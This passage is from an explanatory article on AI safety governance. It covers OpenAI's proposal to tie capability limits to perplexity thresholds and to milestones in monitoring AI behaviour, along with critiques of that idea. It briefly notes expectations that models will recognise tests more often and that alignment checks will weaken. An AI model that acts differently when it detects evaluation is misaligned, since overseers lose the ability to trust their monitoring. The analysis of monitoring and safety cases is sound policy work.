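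Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is probably impossible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. As the example of the three layers shows, that limit could be far too low if the developer overlooked a shared fault.

### Tying progress to understanding

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree on capability limits for their models and cross them only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

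He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

Lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's main test data, which comes from its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

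Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to recognise tests more often. AI could greatly speed up research on pretraining as soon as 2027, and he thinks progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

A shared limit would address the worry that a careful developer will fall behind. OpenAI says it paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A limit based on perplexity also wouldn't require anyone to predict which dangerous ability will appear next.

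But perplexity is an incomplete measure of what a model can do. As Pachocki acknowledges, chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system. Laboratories also use different training and test data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

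The milestone would also be hard to define. Developers want to release new models, so they have an incentive to declare a new monitoring method good enough. A stricter rule could require the method to catch a certain share of real cases of misbehaviour, but developers know of too few such cases to test the method well.

Altman and Brockman have since supported adjustable limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, with the conditions for crossing the first focused on monitorability. They leave open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
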